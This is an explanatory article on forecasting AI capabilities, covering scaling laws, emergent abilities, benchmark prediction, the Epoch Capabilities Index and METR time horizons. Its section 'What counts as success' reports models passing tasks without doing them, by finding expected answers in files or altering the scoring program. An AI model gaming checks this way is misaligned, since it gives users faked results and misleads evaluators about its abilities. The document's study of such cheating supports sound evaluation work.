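A model with a loss of 2.00 gives the actual next token a probability of 13.5% (the geometric mean over all tokens), and one with a loss of 1.94 gives it 14.4%. The difference is small, but GPT-3, with the higher loss, scored 44% on MMLU, while Chinchilla, with the lower loss, scored 67.5%.

If we take these figures at face value, each 0.01 difference in predicted loss between the two models corresponded to about 4 points on MMLU with the original constants and about 7 with the corrected ones. The calculation is crude because the models differed in more than predicted loss, but it shows why a loss forecast that is off by only half a percent can be nearly useless for predicting a test score.

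The loss averages over a huge number of tokens, which makes it easy to predict but hard to interpret. Most of those tokens have nothing to do with law or algebra, and gains on other kinds of text tend to hide a setback on one kind. A benchmark draws on a narrow band of that text and may contain only a few hundred questions. Models with the same loss can also differ substantially in what they can do, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments.

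### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made before the model had finished training. The first was of its final loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The formula was

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where *C* is training compute and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fitted it to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss landed almost exactly on the curve. By the outside estimate of GPT-4's compute used to check McAleese's forecast, the largest of those small runs took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 had needed.

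The second forecast concerned a skill. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The left side is the negative of the average log pass rate over a set of problems *P*. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how the small models had done on them. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reports that the other forecasts were almost as accurate, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

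This is an achievement, but a narrower one than it may seem. The method works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of a success rate of zero is minus infinity. It therefore excludes the problems that small models never solve, which are the ones forecasters are most curious about.

The average logarithm also differs from the score people quote. Suppose a model always solves half the problems and solves the other half in one attempt out of a hundred. Its ordinary average is 50.5%, but its average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 10%. Even a perfect forecast of the average logarithm wouldn't have been enough to predict GPT-4's score of 67.0% on HumanEval as a whole.

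OpenAI acknowledged that some skills remained hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which larger models had a skill that smaller ones lacked. They called these skills emergent and said that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted them.

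Several of the clearest cases come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. One test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's smaller versions scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, but the version trained with about 2 × 10²² operations did far better than chance. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ operations, five times as many. Scores jumped similarly on tests of unscrambling the letters of a word, answering questions in Persian and transcribing phonetic symbols.

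GPT-3's developers drew the wrong conclusion from its results on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. The developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested building a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3, with about eight times as much compute, and it did better than chance on the test.

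Such cases would be bad news for forecasting, because a score stuck at zero gives no hint of when it will rise. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps come from the scoring rule. A task that needs many correct steps in a row, and gives no credit for a partly correct answer, turns steady progress into a sudden success. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With 20 steps, the results are:

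| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Someone who sees only the right-hand column would think the model had suddenly learned the task around the fourth row. The size of the test adds to this effect. A model that already gets 70% of the steps right would most likely fail every task in a test of 200 such tasks.

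Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 and its InstructGPT relatives with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong characters instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they still required the whole answer to be right but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the hand-marked jumps occurred under two of the 39 scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit or none. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

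The 20-step calculation can also be used to make forecasts. Suppose an agent now finishes 36% of 20-step tasks, and a forecaster expects the next model to make half as many mistakes per step. Per-step success then rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the forecast for the whole task is 60%. The weakness of this method is that it assumes the steps succeed or fail independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. An agent that notices its own errors will do better than this forecast, and one that builds on an early mistake may do worse.

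### What the scoring rule doesn't explain

Wei and colleagues had already judged the scoring rule "at best an incomplete explanation". Strict marking can hide progress on intermediate steps, but it doesn't explain why models start getting those steps right. They also pointed to tasks in which the model only has to choose a category, so errors can't compound over a long answer. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was improving in small models while the score was still near chance. This partly supports the view that the score hides gradual progress, but they noted that it didn't let them predict the scale at which the score would improve.

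Other researchers found thresholds after changing what they measured. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores against loss instead of size, using snapshots of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On three BIG-bench tasks, scores stay near chance until the loss falls below a certain point, then climb. The paper also finds that this threshold remains under smoother scoring rules. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that appear at the same time in several continuous measures, such as vocabulary use and word length. Those networks are tiny, so the result shows that real jumps are possible but not how common they are in products.

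A practical objection is more serious for forecasters, because a smooth measure helps them only if they can convert its forecast back into the result they care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on the word-unscrambling task and found that the number of wrong characters, the measure that had made arithmetic look smooth, was only weakly related to getting the word right. A second substitute measure was no better. Even a perfect forecast of it would have given an estimate of exact matches too noisy to use.

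Users often apply a strict scoring rule too, because they need the whole task done correctly. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, even if the model's accuracy per digit has been rising steadily. For these users the jump is just as sudden, even though the mirage argument is mostly right about what happens inside the model family. The argument does give forecasters good reason to look at partial results.

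### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that performance on multiple-choice tests is hard to forecast, even though each answer is a single letter and errors can't compound. They traced the difficulty to the incorrect answer options.

To score a base model on a question, a program takes the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, rescales them to add up to 100%, and marks the question correct if the right option has the highest. In an invented example, a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right option twice the probability that the small model does.

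The researchers tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared the right option with the wrong ones, the share dropped to 40%, and it fell further when they marked each answer only as right or wrong.

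This result qualifies the earlier mirage paper, which Schaeffer also led. In that paper, some jumps disappeared when performance was measured with the Brier score. But in the 2024 study, the Brier score was no easier to predict than the rescaled probabilities, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A smooth curve can therefore still be hard to forecast. The researchers suggest predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well, which may be possible because they tend to move with the probability of the right one as compute grows.

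### Learning from other models' scores

A forecaster can also predict a model's scores from patterns in other models' scores, rather than from compute. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, gathered 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family, its size, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. On randomly withheld results, the network's typical error was under 5 points out of 100, and it explained more than 95% of the variation in scores.

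That test was easy because a predictor given a model's scores with one example and with three can estimate its score with two. When the researchers withheld every result for certain model families on certain tasks, the share explained fell to 86%. Larger models were harder to predict than smaller ones, which is a problem for forecasting the next model.

Emergent tasks were only slightly harder to predict than the rest, at 94% against 95%. One arithmetic task with a well-known jump in performance was among the most predictable, probably because the predictor's data included other models that had made the same jump. This suggests that it helps forecasters to check whether a rival's model already has a skill before deciding that the skill will appear without warning.

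Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analyzed the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval. Their method doesn't require knowing the models' training compute. Three underlying numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. They interpret the first as general capability and the other two as mainly reasoning and programming.

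The method then has two links. In the first, a model's capabilities *S* rise with the logarithm of compute *C*, at a rate that depends on its family *f*:

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

In the second, its error rate *E* on a harder task follows an S-shaped curve in those capabilities, the same curve for all families:

$$\log\frac{E}{1-E} \approx \beta^{\top} S + \alpha$$

Within families, the first link explained more than 90% of the variation in general capability. Because *S* comes from benchmark scores, a forecaster can use the second link alone when a company keeps its compute secret. Ruan and colleagues fitted this second link to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on two sets of agent tasks. They also predicted several supposedly emergent skills from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and predicted the gains that larger models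 would get from writing out their reasoning.

However, they did this using GPT-4's own scores on the simpler tests. The method uses easy measurements of an existing model to estimate the results of difficult ones. To apply it to a future model, someone must first forecast that model's scores on the simpler tests. Several of the benchmarks in the study have also since become saturated.

### Two steps or one

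Recent work on predicting a model's benchmark scores before training it mostly uses two steps. The first predicts the model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers from its training compute, and the second converts that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, one such method trains a ladder of small models using roughly 1% of the target model's compute.

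The second step is the fragile one. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the S-shaped fit is sensitive to its starting values and settings. The paper replaces the two steps with a method from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of each question alongside the ability of each model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against reducing everything to one average loss. It trains a network to predict a range of accuracies from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. A range is more useful than a single figure to a forecaster who has to state a probability.

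*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, without predicting loss first. It finds that with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in compute. This is close to the formula OpenAI used for HumanEval, but applied to ordinary benchmarks.

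The evidence is mixed on whether a model's loss is a good predictor of its skills. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), every run falls on a single curve of task score against loss, whether the researchers repeated the training text or paraphrased it. Those models had between 14 million and 600 million parameters and came from one research project. The cases in which models with equal loss had different skills involved more varied models. Loss may be a good predictor only while a developer keeps the same training recipe, and developers tend to change recipes between generations.

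### Scaling reinforcement learning

All of these methods start from pretraining, which used to be reasonable. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 did as well on average on multiple-choice exam questions as the version tuned with human feedback. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changed that. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained most of its skill at AIME problems during this kind of training, so a forecast based on its pretraining compute would have missed the gain.

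Reinforcement learning also calls for a different curve. The Chinchilla formula describes a loss that keeps creeping downwards, whereas the share of problems solved can't pass 100% and may level off well below it. A model learns from the attempts that earn a reward, so a problem it never solves teaches it very little. A natural choice is a curve that rises from a starting score *R₀* to a ceiling *R*max, and is halfway there when the compute spent on reinforcement learning reaches *C*mid:

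$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + C_{\text{mid}}/C}$$

In an invented example of the difficulty, two training recipes both start at 20%. One has a ceiling of 60% and a halfway point of 10 units of compute, and the other has a ceiling of 80% and a halfway point of 15 units.

| Compute spent | Recipe with a ceiling of 60% | Recipe with a ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 26.7% | 27.1% |
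| 10 | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| 100 | 56.4% | 72.2% |

The recipes differ by less than half a point after 2 units of compute, too little for a test of 500 problems to detect, but by 16 points after 100 units. A developer can't estimate the ceiling until the run's curve begins to bend. In this example, a pilot run with a fiftieth of the compute would be too short, whereas OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from runs that used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

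Compute spent while answering has its own scaling laws. The simplest case is several independent attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem, it solves it at least once in *k* attempts with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Applying this to an average score makes the forecast too optimistic. If every task were equally hard, Astra's 88.0% on SRE-Bench in one attempt would become 99.98% in four. OpenAI reported 99.2%, which leaves about forty times as many tasks unsolved, because Astra fails a few tasks on every attempt. *Item Response Scaling Laws* models the difficulty of individual questions and can account for these differences.

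### When nobody publishes the compute

Since GPT-4, outsiders have had to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's leading models from chips, power and training time, and these estimates need to be accurate. McAleese's estimate for GPT-4 was about four times too low. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, four times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, lowers the loss by 0.034. This is almost exactly the predicted gap between GPT-3 and Chinchilla, so a fourfold error in compute can hide a difference in loss as large as the one between those two models, whose MMLU scores differ by 23 points.

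Compute-based forecasts are therefore most useful to developers, who know the compute and have the results of the small runs. They can tell early whether a pretraining run is on track and decide how to divide a budget between parameters and text. Outsiders often get the small models last. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out nearly three weeks after Astra, so the public had no smaller GPT-6 models from which to predict Astra's skills.

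Outsiders can still use compute to predict whether pretraining will make the next model better. If that model is trained with several times the compute of the last and a similar recipe, its loss will almost certainly be lower and most of its scores somewhat higher. To predict how much it will gain on a particular test, it is usually better to start from the recent trend in measured scores than from an estimate of compute.

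The research on emergence also suggests where to look for the next sudden success. A task with a pass rate near zero could be far out of reach or one model generation away. Forecasters often can't tell which from the pass rate alone, but they often can if they give partial credit, measure the success rate on single steps, or let the model try a hundred times instead of once. A model that gets 80% of the steps right on a 20-step job finishes about 1% of such jobs. If it got 95% of the steps right, it would finish more than a third.

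## Extrapolating measured progress

A forecaster who starts from measured scores doesn't need to know anyone's training budget. The simplest method is a first-order forecast, which assumes that progress on one test will continue at its recent rate. If that rate is measured in percentage points, the forecast soon gives impossible scores. For example, a score that rose from 30% to 50% last year would reach 110% in three years. Continuing the trend in log-odds (the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate) gives 70%, 84% and 93% over those years.

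That curve stays below 100%, but it is little use once the test is saturated, which now takes barely a year for some tests. A longer forecast needs a scale that stays useful longer than individual tests do. Epoch AI builds one by combining many benchmarks, and METR builds another from the time people take to do a task.

### One scale for many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model a single score. They assume that a model *m* should score, on a benchmark *b*,

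$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is large if a small gain in capability takes models from failing most of the benchmark to passing most of it.

In an invented example with all slopes equal to 1, an older model took tests A and B, and a newer one took tests B and C. No model took both A and C. If A has a difficulty of 0, the older model's 73% on it implies a capability of 1. Its 27% on B then implies that B has a difficulty of 2, and the newer model's 73% on B implies a capability of 3. Test B has linked the other two, and the formula can fill in the missing scores:

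| Model | Test A (difficulty 0) | Test B (difficulty 2) | Test C (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older (capability 1) | 73% | 27% | 5%, predicted |
| Newer (capability 3) | 95%, predicted | 73% | 27% |

Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They think the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet.

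On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scores 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is roughly four months of progress at that rate.

The public ECI uses the same method with larger numbers. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out 13 months later, at 167. In September 2026, it estimated the trend over the previous two years at 14 points a year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb based on the models METR has measured, among which a gain of about five points went with a doubling of the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. At 14 points a year, that length would double about every four months.

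Some scores don't fit the formula. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Recent gains have also been uneven. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The index's recent pace is therefore not enough by itself to forecast progress in legal drafting or patient care.

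### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

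A model then attempts each task six times in a harness that METR has chosen after trying the model on a separate, smaller set. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. This is equivalent to

$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%:

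$$t_{80} = h \div 4^{1/\beta}$$

If a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and β is 0.86, its 80% horizon is 2 hours, and it should complete about 23% of 40-hour tasks. The formula would put its 99% horizon at about three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

A horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a task of that length could therefore learn a lot by trying it once.

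A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task either, since a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR means work such as debugging a large system, where each repair reveals the next fault.

### From the first suite to the third

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and replaced its task suite in January 2026. The new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR (2026) used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. Five of those estimates appear below in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

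| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-4's horizon fell by a third and GPT-5's rose by half, although neither model had changed. (METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so its current values differ somewhat from these.) Because the older models moved down and the newer ones moved up, the trend got steeper:

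| Models included | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in a year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates before 2023 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Using one organisation's data, a forecaster can project that horizons will grow to anywhere from 3.6 to 17 times their current length in a year, depending on where the trend line starts. An early start averages over more models but includes years before reasoning models existed. A later start reflects current methods but relies on a few recent models, whose horizons are the least certain.

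That uncertainty soon grew. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January she forecast a longest 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. A few weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double Opus 4.5's figure. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly every task in the suite, and METR needs enough tasks that a model fails to locate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR later warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

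METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones, and models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. According to press reports, the doubling time is about 3.6 months, and leading models can now complete tasks about a working week long.

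A 40-hour working week would be at the top of Cotra's range, but she made her forecast before this suite existed. Joining the new series to the old would be a mistake unless some models had been measured on both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on its first two suites. When one model's horizon was twice another's on the first suite, it was about 2.3 times as long on the second. A chart that switched suites partway would therefore show some growth that came only from the switch.

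### Twelve months from 40 hours

The calculation itself is short. If a horizon starts at *h₀* and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

$$h = h_0 \times 2^{m/d}$$

A horizon of 40 hours, used here as an illustration, would grow in a year to about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, if it doubled every 3.6 months. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 130 hours, or a little over three working weeks.

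The starting value is uncertain too. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that it lies between 20 and 80 hours, which is one doubling either way. The two growth rates give 3.3 and 1.7 doublings in a year, and the forecaster treats these as another 80% range, centred on 2.5 with 0.8 either way. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped in doublings, their widths combine like the sides of a right triangle:

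$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.3 \text{ doublings}$$

The median forecast is then 230 hours, with an 80% range of about 95 to 560. The same method gives these results for other dates:

| Months ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72 hours | 127 hours | 96 hours | 45–200 hours |
| 12 | 131 hours | 403 hours | 230 hours | 95–560 hours |
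| 18 | 238 hours | 1,280 hours | 550 hours | 185–1,640 hours |

At six months, most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the models' current horizon. By 18 months, uncertainty about the growth rate contributes slightly more. The same curve gives a 70% chance that the horizon will be above 160 hours, about a working month, in a year's time.

This range is probably too narrow. It assumes that the trend will continue unchanged and that errors in the starting value and the growth rate are unrelated, but one lucky result for the latest model raises both estimates. The range also leaves out disagreements about what counts as success, which can add more uncertainty than everything in the table.

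### What counts as success

A model sometimes gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in a file or altering the scoring program. METR searches its runs for such cheating with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones. They must then decide whether to count a cheating run as a failure, exclude it from the data or count it as a success.

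METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours under the strictest treatment of cheating, 71 hours under a milder one and more than 270 hours under the most lenient. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. The choice of treatment can therefore change the estimate as much as 16 months of progress would at 3.6 months per doubling.

The estimates vary so widely partly because few of the tasks were hard enough for Sol. The 50% point depends on the longest tasks, so changing the verdict on a handful of them moves it a long way. The two higher estimates are also far beyond 16 hours, the point up to which METR considers its second suite reliable.

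The strictest count, which scores cheating as failure, is more useful for someone who wants finished work, because a faked result doesn't save them the 11 hours. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. A forecast of the next model's horizon has to specify how cheating is scored, as well as the task suite and the success rate. If half the attempts at a new, hard task end in cheating, the headline number will depend more on the scoring rule than on the model.

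### A backtest of six methods

A trend that fits past data well can still predict badly, so it helps to test a forecasting method on past data it wasn't fitted to. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this with 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

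They compared predictions based on training compute with predictions based on release date. In each case, they either predicted the benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve, or first predicted a measure of general capability and then used it to predict the score. They tried two such measures. One was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's scores on the other benchmarks. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) for the best models of their time, in percentage points.

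| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods used only release dates and a measure of general capability. A release date gives no details of how a model was built, but it is a proxy for better algorithms as well as more compute. Only a few models were the best of their time, so the difference between errors of 8.2 and 9.5 points probably means little. Even the best method's error of about 8 points is larger than many of the gaps between rival models.

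Pimpale and colleagues then forecast benchmark scores for the start of 2026, using Elo ratings as an intermediate step because they were public for nearly every leading model. They made separate forecasts for a simple harness and the best public harness. Scores could differ greatly between the two. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. The last column gives the best scores from the end of 2025, as in the AI Digest survey.

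| Test | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best harness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The outcomes are the best published results, so the fair comparison is with the middle column. The curve's forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 too low on Cybench. On both, it was slightly more accurate than the survey's median forecast. On RE-Bench the survey was much closer, but Pimpale and colleagues had no results from a well-tuned harness to work with.

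Both errors have likely explanations. The S-shaped curve had an upper limit of 100% on SWE-bench Verified, but the test's faulty tasks put the realistic ceiling well below that. On Cybench, the forecasters had noticed that few people had yet tried hard to get good results. They also warned that they had left out the growth of test-time compute and might be too conservative. A forecaster using this method should first check whether the test's realistic ceiling is below 100%, then whether developers have recently found a new way to improve scores that isn't reflected in the older data.

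### Guessed human times

METR's task lengths are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most to current forecasts. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and was relying on estimates for the other 26. METR (2026) estimated in March that errors in task lengths might be inflating the best models' 50% horizons, and that correcting for them could lower those horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

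METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out everyone who gave up or got the task wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for those failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's adjustment would lower a 12-hour horizon to about 8 hours, while this one would raise it to between 15 and 18.

The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, even though a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the slope of the trend stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling, an error that large would move the date of a given milestone about five months earlier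 or later.

The exception is an error that grows with task length. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who finish faster than ordinary professionals. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be rising faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### Tidy tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A program can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few include penalties for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He also considers the group of human testers very small and unrepresentative.

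METR accepts much of this. It says its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do worse on messier ones. It compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, since someone familiar with the code would often be much faster. Naam points out that in companies' internal records, the tasks models complete at the same success rate are far shorter.

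METR's best reply is that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the length of the horizon than on its growth. A forecaster can reasonably expect next year's model to handle longer software tasks of the kind METR uses, but would need separate evidence about an employee's job to conclude that a model with a 40-hour horizon could do a week of it.

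### Steps of unequal size

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that no measure of AI has equal steps, a problem that better tasks wouldn't solve. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, but the step from 40% to 50% on a benchmark may be easier or harder than the step from 80% to 90%. Without equal steps, nobody can tell whether capability itself is speeding up.

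Both of the long-lived scales have this problem. The ECI's units come from the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. Whether growth is exponential also depends on the units, since a horizon that doubles every four months grows exponentially when measured in hours but linearly when measured in doublings.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) measured how uneven the time scale is. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. The paper instead fitted a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going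 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The dates suggest that the easy stretch doesn't explain much of the trend, because models crossed it more slowly than the harder stretch that followed. By Lee's rounded figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1 21 months later, doubling about every six months. It then rose to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in 14 months, doubling every three and a half. Even at the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, the doubling time was under five months. So if Fithian is right, the recent acceleration is more impressive than it looks on METR's chart.

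Many forecasts don't need equal steps. Forecasters can ask whether the 50% horizon will exceed 160 hours even if the hundredth hour was harder to gain than the tenth. Lewis's objection applies to claims such as "the next model will be twice as big a leap", and forecasters can avoid most of those by predicting a specific measurement instead.

### Too few independent measurements

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the data instead. His sample covers 62 models up to 12 August 2026, selected for the purpose rather than a complete list. Only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a horizon from METR's second suite. None of the 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, has a horizon from that suite, so a forecaster who wants to know when an open-weight model will match today's Astra has to use the ECI or another benchmark.

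The other problem is that most of the evidence comes from one source. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, or 73%. The whole record is about as diverse as one drawn evenly from two sources. METR's 52 horizons were measured with the same tasks, human times and scoring rules. A flaw in any of these could affect all 52 results, so they aren't independent confirmations of a trend.

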